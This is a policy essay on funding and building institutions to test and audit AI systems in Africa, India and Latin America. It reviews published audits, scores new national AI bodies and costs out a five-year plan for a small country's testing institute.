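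Neither the ministry nor the funder has published the report, so outsiders cannot check these figures or learn whether the ministry followed the advice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also mention a second unreleased national audit, of a system that matches jobseekers with jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an August employment audit, does not replace it, because it covers Barcelona's public agency and an EU research project paid for it.

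Galdon Clavell and Magaard want contracts to guarantee publication before an audit begins, a protection similar to a statistical office's release calendar.

### The published audit of Robot Laura

Robot Laura is Brazilian software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is getting worse. By 2021 it had analysed more than 8.6 million patient visits at about 40 hospitals and clinics. It uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours, along with details such as age, sex and length of stay, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Each hospital's medical staff decide what score counts as high risk.

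The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Laura and published the full report. The company behind Laura was already a partner in the bank's AI programme and volunteered for the audit, according to a blog post from the bank. Companies that volunteer may have better systems than those that refuse, so published audits could make AI in the region look better than it is.

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) summarises earlier studies of the software. In one, the best algorithm had an area under the curve of 0.961, against 0.697 for a standard hospital warning score. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alerts that are right and the share of cases caught, was only 0.671. The child-welfare model would have an F1 score of about 0.08. None of the studies had compared results for different groups of patients.

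Eticas made that comparison with 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The system predicted death for 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died, and for 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died. The developers had set it to predict too many deaths so that it would miss few, and its miss rate was 5% to 6%.

Among patients aged 18 to 39, however, the system's warnings were right for 67.9% of the men and only 39.3% of the women. Some of this gap is expected if fewer young women die, since rarer events produce more false alarms. But the system also missed deaths among these women at 1.43 times the rate of the comparison group, which rarity does not explain. The figures for young women are rough because all the records contain only about 350 to 500 deaths in total.

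Eticas advised the company to warn hospitals that the system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, to adjust the alert level, and to publish error rates for each group. Hospitals elsewhere in Brazil can read this advice and check their own patients, which childhood offices in the other country cannot do.

### Thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia

Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas assessed thirteen AI projects with the German agency GIZ. They included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool that identifies cashew disease from photographs in Ghana, and chatbots that give farming advice in Kenya and India. The assessors questioned each team, studied its documents, data or code, and wrote a report on the risks and how to reduce them.

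Most of the projects were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields, the assessors recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. The team behind a farming chatbot had carefully checked its answers against trusted sources but had no organised defence against malicious instructions and no plan for AI failures. Several organisations supplied the chatbot's data and models, and it was unclear which of them would be responsible if a farmer received bad advice.

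The assessors found significant risks in every project. This may reflect the method as much as the projects, since a thorough reviewer can probably find something to improve in any young system. The exercise shows that teams in these countries will open their work to outsiders when a funder asks. But they have little reason beyond goodwill to follow the advice, since doing so earns them no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts.

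### Whether AI safety institutes cover these systems

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that none of the new AI institutions has a mandate to examine systems like these. Some of their evidence is wrong because they treat the *International AI Safety Report* as the institutes' own output. Bengio and colleagues explain that an independent writing team had full discretion over its content. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the British institute helped run its secretariat. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, which the writers left out in 2026 to concentrate on emerging risks. The report's narrower scope is therefore weak evidence of what the institutes are allowed to do.

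The paper also gives the institutes' network eleven members, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten. The first paper puts the average institute's budget at $10 million. At that average, ten institutes would have $100 million in total, and Britain's £66 million alone would account for most of it.

Some institutes pay attention to systems already in use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises testers to use a system as its real users do and to keep monitoring it after release. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes how another Singaporean public agency turned a testing pilot into a continuing programme. Britain's institute also evaluates AI after release, according to the OECD.

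The criticism better fits the joint guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which covers only automated tests of models and assumes that testers will use existing tests. It does not cover red-teaming, how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the members promised to share information and tools with countries at all levels of development. But none of these documents describes an audit of a welfare or child-protection system in a poor country.

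### Money and control

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that skills follow funded demand, based partly on their own projects. Small teams carried out each project on a modest budget, and each happened because a funder chose to pay for it. The two also point out that American securities law created work for financial auditors in the 1930s, and that World Bank lending rules helped create a profession of environmental assessors in developing countries.

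They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of any grant or loan for an AI system and to budget for the evaluation. As far as they know, none of the dozen or so institutions that provide most AI funding for development does this yet.

Eticas, which sells audits, would gain from such a rule, and Galdon Clavell is also president of an association of algorithmic auditors, as the paper discloses. This is a reason to look for other evidence that audits are cheap and that skills are not the obstacle, though it does not make the findings wrong. The paper attributes the low costs partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new team would not have.

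Adan and colleagues put more weight on control over resources, which they also found to be a problem in the joint tests. In one of their African cases, American researchers tested medical AI with knowledge of herbal remedies from ten African countries, drawn from published sources. No author worked at an African institution. Adan and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

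The child-welfare audit supports their view, though they did not study it. The auditors had funding, the necessary skills, and access to the ministry's data under a confidentiality agreement, but they lacked the right to publish, and more money would not have given it to them.

Two Eticas researchers carried out the Robot Laura audit with advice from a professor in Barcelona, so the money spent on a Brazilian audit built up a foreign firm's experience. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this danger and say that the countries where systems run must build and keep the ability to evaluate them. A requirement to hire auditors would not achieve this unless it also included rules on who could be hired.

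The two papers disagree less about access than they seem to. Adan and colleagues stress that many rigorous tests need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that auditors mostly need to know what happened to the people a system scored. The first point matters more for testing a company's newest model for dangerous abilities, and the second for auditing a welfare algorithm. But a ministry usually holds those people's records, so auditors of a welfare algorithm need permission too.

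Galdon Clavell and Magaard present the Demographic and Health Surveys as a model of what long-term funding can build, but under American funding foreign specialists did much of the analysis, and that funding stopped in 2025. Demand from domestic users, who remain when a donor leaves, protected some Latin American statistical offices.

Requirements can also fail without enforcement. New York City made employers commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one, even though the city has plenty of skilled auditors. Medical journals had more success in 2005, when they refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. The journals could enforce the rule because researchers needed to publish. But those researchers already knew how to run trials,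 so the example is good evidence that a requirement can bring hidden results into the open but weaker evidence that it can create skills where there are few.

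## The founding record of new AI bodies, 2024 to 2026

Requiring audits achieves little in a country where nobody can carry them out or judge the results. Between November 2024 and October 2026, India and five African countries founded, announced or planned national AI bodies that might do this work. Launch statements and policy papers show what each government intended, but they give much less detail about budgets, staff and powers.

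Some of these bodies exist to test AI, and others mainly to promote it. A body that the government judges by how many ministries adopt AI has a reason not to look hard for faults. Argentina's statistical institute had a similar problem because it belonged to the ministry that a bad inflation figure would embarrass.

### Kenya

Kenya's AI safety institute is the only one of the six with a published record in international testing, which consists of its fraud tasks and Kiswahili marking in the joint exercises. Its founding is harder to trace. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the special envoy for technology, represented the country at the first meeting of the international network of institutes, held in San Francisco in November 2024.

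The Government of Kenya published its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) four months later. According to *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, a summary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the government would write local safety standards, check AI systems against them and perhaps set up a national institute for AI safety. Yet an AI safety institute already represented Kenya abroad. The strategy may have meant a larger body with its own law, or the existing institute may have been little more than a few officials at the time.

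Adan and colleagues say the institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but they cite no source for either. The public record shows no founding law, host ministry, budget or funder, and no duty to test AI or right to publish without permission. Each joint report names four Kenyan staff, so the institute does have people, but we don't know who pays them.

Later plans have not made the safety institute's position clearer. On 30 June 2026 the cabinet set up a standing committee to steer AI policy. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes the other bodies in the government's draft AI policy, including a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat in the ICT ministry, but does not mention the safety institute among them.

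Kenya's AI Bill 2026 would add an advisory committee with members from government, science, business and civil society, according to the accountancy firm EY (2026). It would also classify AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and rights. Such a law creates demand for testing, because someone has to check whether high-risk systems are safe. If parliament gave this job to the institute by name, the institute would gain both a legal basis and domestic users. If the job went to the new council, the institute could end up like the Dominican Republic's statistical office, which lost its most important work to the central bank. Kenya's general election in August 2027 may also bring the institute its first change of government.

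### India

India's government announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies rather than a single laboratory. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion). The mission's "safe and trusted AI" component received 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million), which is 0.2% of the total and roughly half a million dollars a year.

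India funds its institute with its own money, which is unusual among the six. More than two-fifths of the mission's budget goes to computing power for Indian researchers and companies. A tester in Chennai could in principle run a model on subsidised public machines, while the African benchmark teams had to apply to American companies for computing credits.

The network resembles the early Indian Statistical Institute, which also stood outside the civil service and recruited from universities. Academics keep their posts when a project ends, so brain drain may do less harm. But a university team that has published its paper has little reason to repeat a test every year, and the founding announcement gave no partner a duty to do so or the power to demand access to a system. Academics can usually publish their own research, though a ministry that lends them its data may attach conditions.

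### Eswatini

On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, an organisation that provides AI training and expertise, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the authority will provide leadership, knowledge of standards and national coordination, and AICE Africa will provide technical work and training.

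A standards authority is a promising host because it already does inspection and certification. The testing laboratory is only a proposal. It would assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and social conditions. The centre will begin with the authority's own operations, then offer training and services to industry. It may later certify AI systems, but only once it has accreditation, qualified staff and validated methods. This order makes sense because a certificate from a body that cannot test AI systems could mislead buyers more than no certificate would.

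The standards the centre has chosen will not supply the tests. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing those risks. An inspector can check all of this without asking a chatbot any questions, so a bank could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still run a chatbot that gives poor answers in siSwati. To detect those poor answers, the centre would have to write its own questions and marking guide.

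There is also a possible conflict of interest. The authority is developing an AI platform called EswasaOne, with a chat interface, to handle certification and inspection. If AICE Africa builds it, the centre's technical partner will be supplying AI to the body that judges AI. The laboratory could start by having an outside party test EswasaOne and then publishing the result.

The launch report gives no budget, staff numbers or funder for the centre, and no rule on publishing results.

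### Rwanda

Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. Nkurunziza (2026) reported in *Rwanda’s AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* that the government had not yet made the agency's structure, operations or timetable public. The cabinet decision is the agency's only documented legal basis.

In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, ICT minister Paula Ingabire called the agency "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development". Its main purpose is to promote AI, though its mandate also covers ethics and safety, alongside government projects, research, skills and commercialisation. Ingabire listed five problems for it to solve: slow implementation, a lack of usable data, too little computing power, a shortage of talent and too little investment. The list does not include evaluating whether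 the resulting systems work.

The agency takes over the work of an AI office inside the ICT ministry, which will oversee its creation, iAfrica reports. The agency still needed a management team when the cabinet approved it, and nobody has published its budget. The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* mentions about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million) from partners such as the Gates Foundation, but that money supports a separate programme, the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. Still, the hub's funding shows that foreign donors are ready to pay for putting AI to use, and the agency may find it harder to raise money for testing.

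Rwanda's utilities regulator is a better candidate to run AI testing than the new agency. The country's 2023 AI policy lets the regulator act against systems that breach national ethical guidelines. As a regulator, it does not have to meet targets for AI adoption, though it helped the ministry write the policy. The new agency could provide the computers and technical staff, while the regulator chose what to test and published the findings.

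### Namibia

Namibia's National AI Institute opened on 23 September 2026. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology set up the institute and designed it around four gaps that the country's own assessment had found.

The commission had released an assessment of Namibia's readiness for AI in August 2025. The assessment found no clear structure for governing AI and no regulatory framework, according to NAMPA's *NCRST Readiness Assessment Report reveals lack of AI regulatory framework* (2025). *Namibia* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026), by the commission's chief executive and two colleagues, lists weaknesses in data, infrastructure, local expertise, financing and cybersecurity as well as regulation.

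The institute took some time to set up. In the Windhoek Express article *Ministry focuses on responsible use of AI*, an information ministry spokesperson described a plan for an institute under the higher education ministry. The research commission would direct the project, and the information ministry would have seats on its steering committee.

Starting from a published diagnosis is an advantage, because anyone can check in a few years whether the gaps have narrowed. The institute's parent, a research commission, also has some distance from the ministries that buy AI. But the commission is also drafting the national AI strategy, so the institute's findings could reflect badly on it. The public record does not yet include a budget, a staff count, a duty to test AI systems or a right to publish the results, and it is unclear whether the institute will test anything.

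### Nigeria

Nigeria's National AI Trust has remained a plan for longer than any of the other bodies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* records that the government announced the cabinet's approval on 4 February 2025. The same tracker lists the Trust as under deliberation again from 12 June 2026, when the digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, presented his vision for it in London. Further meetings followed in Lagos and Abuja.

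According to the OECD, the Trust would have ten AI experts and two ministers as trustees, with a mandate to mobilise resources and provide oversight. iAfrica explains that the trustees would not run AI systems or programmes themselves. The Trust could therefore commission tests but would not carry them out. It would also raise money for AI while overseeing it, which is much the same conflict that Rwanda's agency faces.

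CcHUB, an African innovation organisation, leads the design work with support from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. The organisers have at least asked the right questions. *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust*, published by CcHUB, lists legal longevity, financial independence and the fair selection of trustees among the topics of the meetings. Microsoft, whose products the trust may one day examine, took part in the London meeting, according to its host, Warwick Business School.

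Tijani said the Trust will outlast the present government if it can "demonstrate impact and show its value". The history of statistical offices supports this only in part. Users helped protect the offices in Brazil and Peru, but Argentina's government took over the price index even though it was extremely useful. Useful work gives people a reason to object to interference, but it doesn't stop a president from cancelling the presidential directive the Trust is currently based on. Nigeria votes in early 2027, and the Trust may not have published anything by then.

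Ministers would hold two of the twelve trustee seats. The government has not yet decided who appoints the other ten, how long they serve or who can remove them, so it is unclear how independent the board would be. The plans do not yet include a budget, staff or any rule on publication.

### Scoring the six bodies

The table scores each body on five conditions that helped statistical offices last. A body gets 1 point if official statements or published documents show that the condition is in place, ½ if they show a plan or a partial version, and 0 if they contain no evidence of it. "Users" means people in the country who would receive and need its test results.

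| Body | Role in testing | Domestic money | Board | Pay | Users | Publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI safety institute | Intended | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya's AI safety institute | Tests with other countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Eswatini's centre | Planned | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Nigeria's Trust | Oversight only | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Rwanda's agency | Mostly promotes AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
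| Namibia's institute | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya gets half a point because its staff publish with other institutes but have no documented right to publish alone. Eswatini gets half a point because its centre plans to serve local businesses and public institutions.

A zero usually means that the government has published nothing, and some of these bodies surely have budgets and salaries. A body with a low score at its founding can still survive, as Mexico's statistical institute did for 23 years before it became autonomous. High scores can also mislead, as in Peru, where the law required a board that was not operating when researchers looked for it.

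The empty pay column is the most worrying. None of the six has published a pay scale or said that it is allowed to depart from civil service rates, although AI testers are probably harder to keep than statisticians. A government that wants to test AI could settle this before it hires anyone, when there are no staff who might resist changes to their salaries.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

In April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Journalists found that its bibliography cited research that did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within weeks and said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated references without verifying them.

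Language models can produce fake references with believable titles and real journals. An official can catch them by looking up every reference. At ten minutes each, one person could check 70 references in less than two working days. This is about the simplest test an official could run on an AI system's output, and nobody in the department had run it properly before publication.

South Africa had the skills. Its universities built the SAfriSenti collection of labelled tweets, and Lelapa AI trained its own language model. But these people worked outside the department, which had no routine for bringing them in. A testing body could fill that gap by checking documents and systems before ministries release them, much as Peru's outside commission checked the poverty figures.

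The government's decision to open the draft to comment also limited the harm, because outsiders could check the bibliography before the policy took effect. But the harm was still considerable, since the several new public AI bodies that the draft would have created now had to wait. A new evaluation institution that made the same mistake in one of its own reports might not recover, because it would have little besides its reputation for careful checking.

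### The international setting

Of the six bodies, only Kenya's belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which still has its original ten members. Late in 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

The new name suits a network that could teach measurement to newcomers, but newcomers now have fewer chances to learn by doing. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. Kenya went from marking answers to writing tasks in five months. To take the next step, running the models itself, it needs the members to hold another exercise or give it the means to work alone.

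Countries outside the network have fewer options. A research network for the Global South launched in 2026, and African researchers have proposed a safety institute for the whole continent. A research network can help testers in Windhoek and Mbabane share questions and compare results, but it cannot compel a ministry or a company to give them access.

South African President Cyril Ramaphosa has proposed a mechanism for evaluating AI within BRICS, the group that grew out of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It would include countries that the existing network leaves out. Indian testers could mark answers in Hindi and Telugu, two languages that the existing network tested in 2025 without an Indian member. China could supply computing power, and its developers make the best open-weight models, which any member could download and test.

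China's strength would also be the main difficulty, because if Chinese institutions ran the tests, they would control the infrastructure and often judge their own country's products. The existing network has the same problem with American models. Small countries might do best to take part in both groups, because each has more reason to look for faults in the other's models than in its own. If the groups reached different results on the same model, a small institute would know where to spend its limited testing time.

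## How far the comparison holds, with a worked plan for a small country

The lessons from statistical offices about donors, brain drain and political interference apply fairly well to a new AI testing body. The comparison is weaker on legal power, how long a measurement stays useful and agreed standards.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A statistics law can oblige households and firms to answer and can fine those that refuse, but such a law has little force over a foreign AI developer with no office in the country. A refusal also does more damage in AI evaluation. A household survey that loses 5% of its sample becomes slightly less reliable, but if the only company behind a closed model refuses access, nobody else can test the model.

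A country could pass a law requiring access to models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's website, contrasts the EU's AI Office, which has legal guarantees of access, with institutes elsewhere that rely on voluntary commitments. But the EU is a very large market. Dias notes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a Partnership on AI brief drawing on interviews with 20 practitioners, that the EU's AI rules provoked threats of tariffs, and that most developing economies could not withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. American privacy law also stops companies from giving users' communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the two governments have a suitable agreement.

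A government has more power as a customer. A health ministry that buys a chatbot can sign a contract that gives it test accounts, access to records, notice of model changes and the right to publish results. Such contracts cover only the systems the state buys, not the chatbots people use on their own phones, though testers can still send those chatbots questions as ordinary users.

AI tests also stop being useful sooner than surveys do. The host of *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from the American research group Epoch AI, says that the leading models score near the top of most benchmarks within months, and of very good ones within a year or two. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

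This is a bigger problem for anyone ranking the strongest models than for a health ministry. A question about the right dose of a malaria drug stays valid until the treatment guidelines change, but a model's test result can go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model. A small institution can therefore reuse most of its questions, provided it repeats its tests.

Shops constantly replace their products, so price statisticians compare the prices of products on sale in both periods. Suppose a chatbot test has 200 questions, and the testers replace 50 each year. On the 150 that remain, the chatbot's score rises from 80% to 86%, but it gets only 70% of the new questions right, so its overall score is 82%. The new questions may be harder, in which case the six-point rise on the old ones is the better measure of progress. Or the old questions may have leaked into the chatbot's training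 data. Testers can check for leaked questions by rewording some of the old ones, since a chatbot that has memorised them will probably do worse on the new wording.

Testers also have few agreed standards. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026, Mantell and Stewart listed the results of eight benchmark reviews. The reviewers verified one benchmark, found flaws in three and lacked the information to judge the other four. Even a sound benchmark may not suit a given country. BBQ, a common test of social bias, covers race, religion and disability but not caste. Dias describes how Indian researchers had to edit its question templates by hand, have people check them, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures before they could test anything.

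Nigeria's statisticians could defend a surprising GDP figure by citing the UN's accounting rules, while an AI tester whom a supplier accuses of unfairness has far fewer agreed standards to cite. Statisticians did not start with agreed standards either. Mahalanobis had been running sample surveys in Bengal for a decade before he chaired the UN body that drafted guidance on them, and much of his authority there came from his results.

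An AI tester's job is easier than a statistical office's in one respect, because some results from abroad can be reused. A British census contains no information about Uganda's population, but a British test of a model is partly informative about the same model in Uganda. A small country can therefore leave much of the testing of general abilities to others and concentrate on its own languages, services and types of fraud.

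### Choosing a home for the institution

The record gives each possible home something in its favour and something against it:

| Home | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Quick to set up and close to decisions | Argentina's economy ministry took over its price index, and ministries also buy the AI |
| Statutory agency | Can recruit directly | Needs a law, and pay stayed low at many statistical agencies |
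| Standards body | Already inspects and certifies | Often short of staff, and may earn fees from the firms it judges |
| University | Trains its own replacements and is used to publishing | Cannot demand access, and gains little from repeating a test |
| Statistical office | Has sampling skills and interviewers across the country | Has to keep data on individual firms confidential |
| Regional body | Can share the cost of expensive tests | Cannot compel a member country's ministry |

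It would be better for the statistical office to lend its interviewers and advise on sampling than to run AI tests itself. Its staff already know how to draw a sample and mark answers consistently, but the UN principles require the office to keep data on individual firms confidential and use them only for statistics. An AI test is useful because it identifies the product that failed. If the same office promised confidentiality to a phone company's accountants and then published the faults of that company's chatbot, firms might become less willing to answer its surveys.

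A standards body avoids that conflict, but one practitioner Dias interviewed said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI. Dias suggests that countries that find technical tests difficult could begin by checking how organisations manage AI. These checks are cheaper but, like the standards Eswatini's centre has chosen, would not catch a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

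Dias concludes that many public agencies cannot do all the testing themselves and should support outside testers. For a small country I would combine two of the homes, putting a unit with its own line in the national budget inside an existing regulator and having a university supply some of the testers. The regulator would give the unit legal standing. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, count data protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries, and such laws usually create an authority with some power to demand information. The university would also be a source of new recruits. Parliament could give the unit its own law later, once ministries and hospitals rely on its results. Mexico's statistical institute followed that order.

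### One institute for a continent

Segun and colleagues, 25 researchers mostly based in Africa, propose an AI safety institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study the risks of AI in the region and develop policy. It would also seek access to powerful computers so that it could evaluate the most advanced models. They also want test suites in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. Among other things, the forum would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members.

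The proposal's evidence of need comes from a worldwide index of responsible AI, whose researchers found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed. Adan and Wiaterek, who co-wrote the proposal, also led the study of who controls AI testing in Africa, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

Pooling makes sense for expensive tests, because testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities costs the same whether the result serves five million people or five hundred million. A company is also less likely to ignore a group of fifty countries than a single small one. No single minister could close a regional body, and the regional schools in Abidjan, Yaoundé and Dakar show that shared institutions can produce trained people.

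The case against pooling is mostly about systems already in use. A regional institute could not make a member country's welfare ministry hand over its records, and the law might forbid the ministry to send them abroad. Dias reports that AICE Africa had to adopt costly techniques that leave data on local devices, because of Kenya's data protection act and rules elsewhere in the region that keep data within national borders. Members would also have to agree on what to publish, and a government whose system had failed would take part in that decision. *AI Safety Institutes* lists confidentiality and differing legal mandates as obstacles even among rich countries' institutes.

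The suite would also leave out most African languages. Africans speak between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, so a suite covering 25 would include less than 2% of them, though a much larger share of speakers. Speakers of the rest would need someone in their own country to write their tests. The proposal also leaves open who would host and fund the institute. If donors funded it, it could end up answering to them, as statistical offices did, but it would have no national parliament or finance ministry that might take over the funding.

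A regional institute could test the models that many countries use, while national bodies test the systems their own governments buy. A country should not wait for the regional institute before it starts its own testing, because its ministries are buying AI now.

### A five-year plan

Suppose a country of five million people has two widely spoken local languages, a government budget of $1 billion a year and nobody who tests AI. The figures below are illustrative and use 2026 prices.

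In the first year, six staff would list every AI system that public bodies use and get testing rights added to new contracts. They would also test the health ministry's chatbot in both local languages. In the second year, they would test two more systems and compare a welfare or hospital algorithm's predictions with what later happened to people. From the third year, each of four pairs of testers would produce one new test and repeat an old one every year, and the institution would announce the release dates in advance. By the fifth year, the institution should be able to run its own part of an international exercise.

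| Thousands of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3 to 5, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (6, then 10, then 12) | 175 | 290 | 350 |
| Question writers and markers | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Model access and rented chips | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Training with an established institute | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Office, travel and legal costs | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 450 | 500 |

The five-year total is $2.25 million, slightly less than India set aside for the "safe and trusted AI" part of its national programme. The largest yearly budget is 0.05% of government spending.

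Eight of the twelve staff are testers, who cost $30,000 each. The others are a director ($45,000), a lawyer and an editor ($25,000 each) and an administrator ($15,000). An Epoch AI job advertisement, *Researcher, Evaluations*, offers $115,000 to $200,000 for similar work done remotely in the United States. Paying eight testers the lower figure would cost $920,000, nearly twice the budget. The plan therefore has to allow for people leaving. If a quarter of the testers leave each year, the institution needs to hire two a year to keep eight, and four or five of the eight will have at least two years' experience.

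**Questions and marking.** Each new test has 1,000 questions in each language, enough for a margin of error of about 2.5 points on a score of 80%. This size is realistic: Dias describes how Tattle, an Indian organisation, gathered social workers, journalists and members of affected communities to write 1,001 Hindi prompts about hate speech and sex crimes. If each question takes 20 minutes to write and two people each spend four minutes marking each answer, a test takes about 930 hours of work, which costs about $7,500 at $8 an hour. Two teams should each write half the questions, as in Mahalanobis's overlapping samples.

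**Model access.** LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives only one 2026 price, $10 to $50 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This estimate assumes $10 for reading and $50 for writing. The testers ask the 2,000 questions five times each, for 10,000 answers. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 1,500, the answers cost $800. Having a second model mark every answer, reading 2,500 tokens and writing 400 each time, adds $450. One test then costs $1,250, a sixth of what the human writers and markers cost.

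Testing agents costs far more because an agent rereads its work at every step. If an agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 in one attempt, that attempt costs $25. Running 150 tasks five times each would cost $18,750, so the plan allows for one such exercise a year.

**Computing.** The remaining $30,000 or so is for renting chips for open-weight models. At $5 an hour per chip, it covers 6,000 hours on one chip, or 750 hours on a machine with eight, the most that Dias says medium to large models need. The institution should rent by the hour, because the most powerful option on Google Cloud costs about $64,000 a month, according to Dias, and reserving it would use up the money in two weeks.

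Copying a large foreign benchmark would be a poor use of these funds. HELM, a Stanford project, tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. According to Dias, it spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used 19,500 chip-hours on open ones. Those hours would cost another $97,500 at the same rate of $5 per chip-hour. The total exceeds two years of this plan's budget for models and chips.

Prices may fall, since Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI was getting thirteen times cheaper each year. But testers have to use the same model as the ministry, which may be new and expensive. Adan and colleagues also point out that African users pay more for the same useful output in languages that models handle poorly. Bills in dollars add an exchange-rate risk. If the local currency loses 30% of its value, a $60,000 bill rises by 43% in local money.

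### Who pays, and what is left when a grant ends

The government could fund the institution from its ordinary budget or from a 1% levy on every AI system that public bodies buy. If they buy $10 million worth a year, the levy raises $100,000. Every supplier pays it regardless of test results, so it gives the testers no reason to be lenient. Donors could contribute through a common fund. Dias also mentions development banks, foundations and a planned UN Global Fund for AI. Local companies with foreign clients might pay for tests, since one practitioner told Dias that EU rules drive much of their interest. But the institution would then earn fees from firms it judges.

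Suppose a grant stops at the start of year four. The table shows what the institution can still do each year if the grant had paid 30% of its budget, and if it had paid 80%.

| | Full budget | 30% grant ends | 80% grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left | $500,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Testers | 8 | 5 | 1, plus the director |
| New tests a year | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Repeated tests a year | 4 | 2 | 1 |
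| Models and chips | $60,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |

After losing 30%, the institution is smaller but can still choose, run and publish its own tests. With 18 months' notice, it can shrink from eight testers to five by not replacing those who leave. It also gives up its training partner, which should matter less by then.

After losing 80%, it keeps a director and one tester, who can produce one new test a year. The institution still formally exists, but if each of them has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both remain is only 56% after one year and 32% after two. If one left, the other would have to train a replacement while doing all the work. Longer notice would help little, since the gap is far too large for ordinary departures to close.

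What the grant pays for matters as well as its size. Salaries come to $350,000, or 70% of the full budget. A donor and a finance ministry might easily agree that the government will pay the staff while the grant covers questions, models and travel. Statistical offices worked under this arrangement for decades. When the grant ended, the country would have twelve salaried testers and support staff but no money for testing until another donor arrived with its own list of tests.

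To avoid this, the government should pay part of every budget line from the first year, and the institution should be free to move money from salaries to testing. The grant can then pay for temporary work, such as training, and for extra tests that the institution could drop. A donor who insists on paying 80% could set aside part of the money each year. Saving $50,000 a year for three years would give the institution $150,000 to use when its funding falls. That would more than double what it could spend in year four and give it time to argue for a bigger share of the national budget.

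### AI agents as testers

Eight testers are a lot for a country that has none, but AI agents can already do some of the work. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) used agents to write workplace exams automatically, because such tests are expensive to build and keep up to date.

The best evidence on how much more agents can do comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work and marks the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two of the six models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

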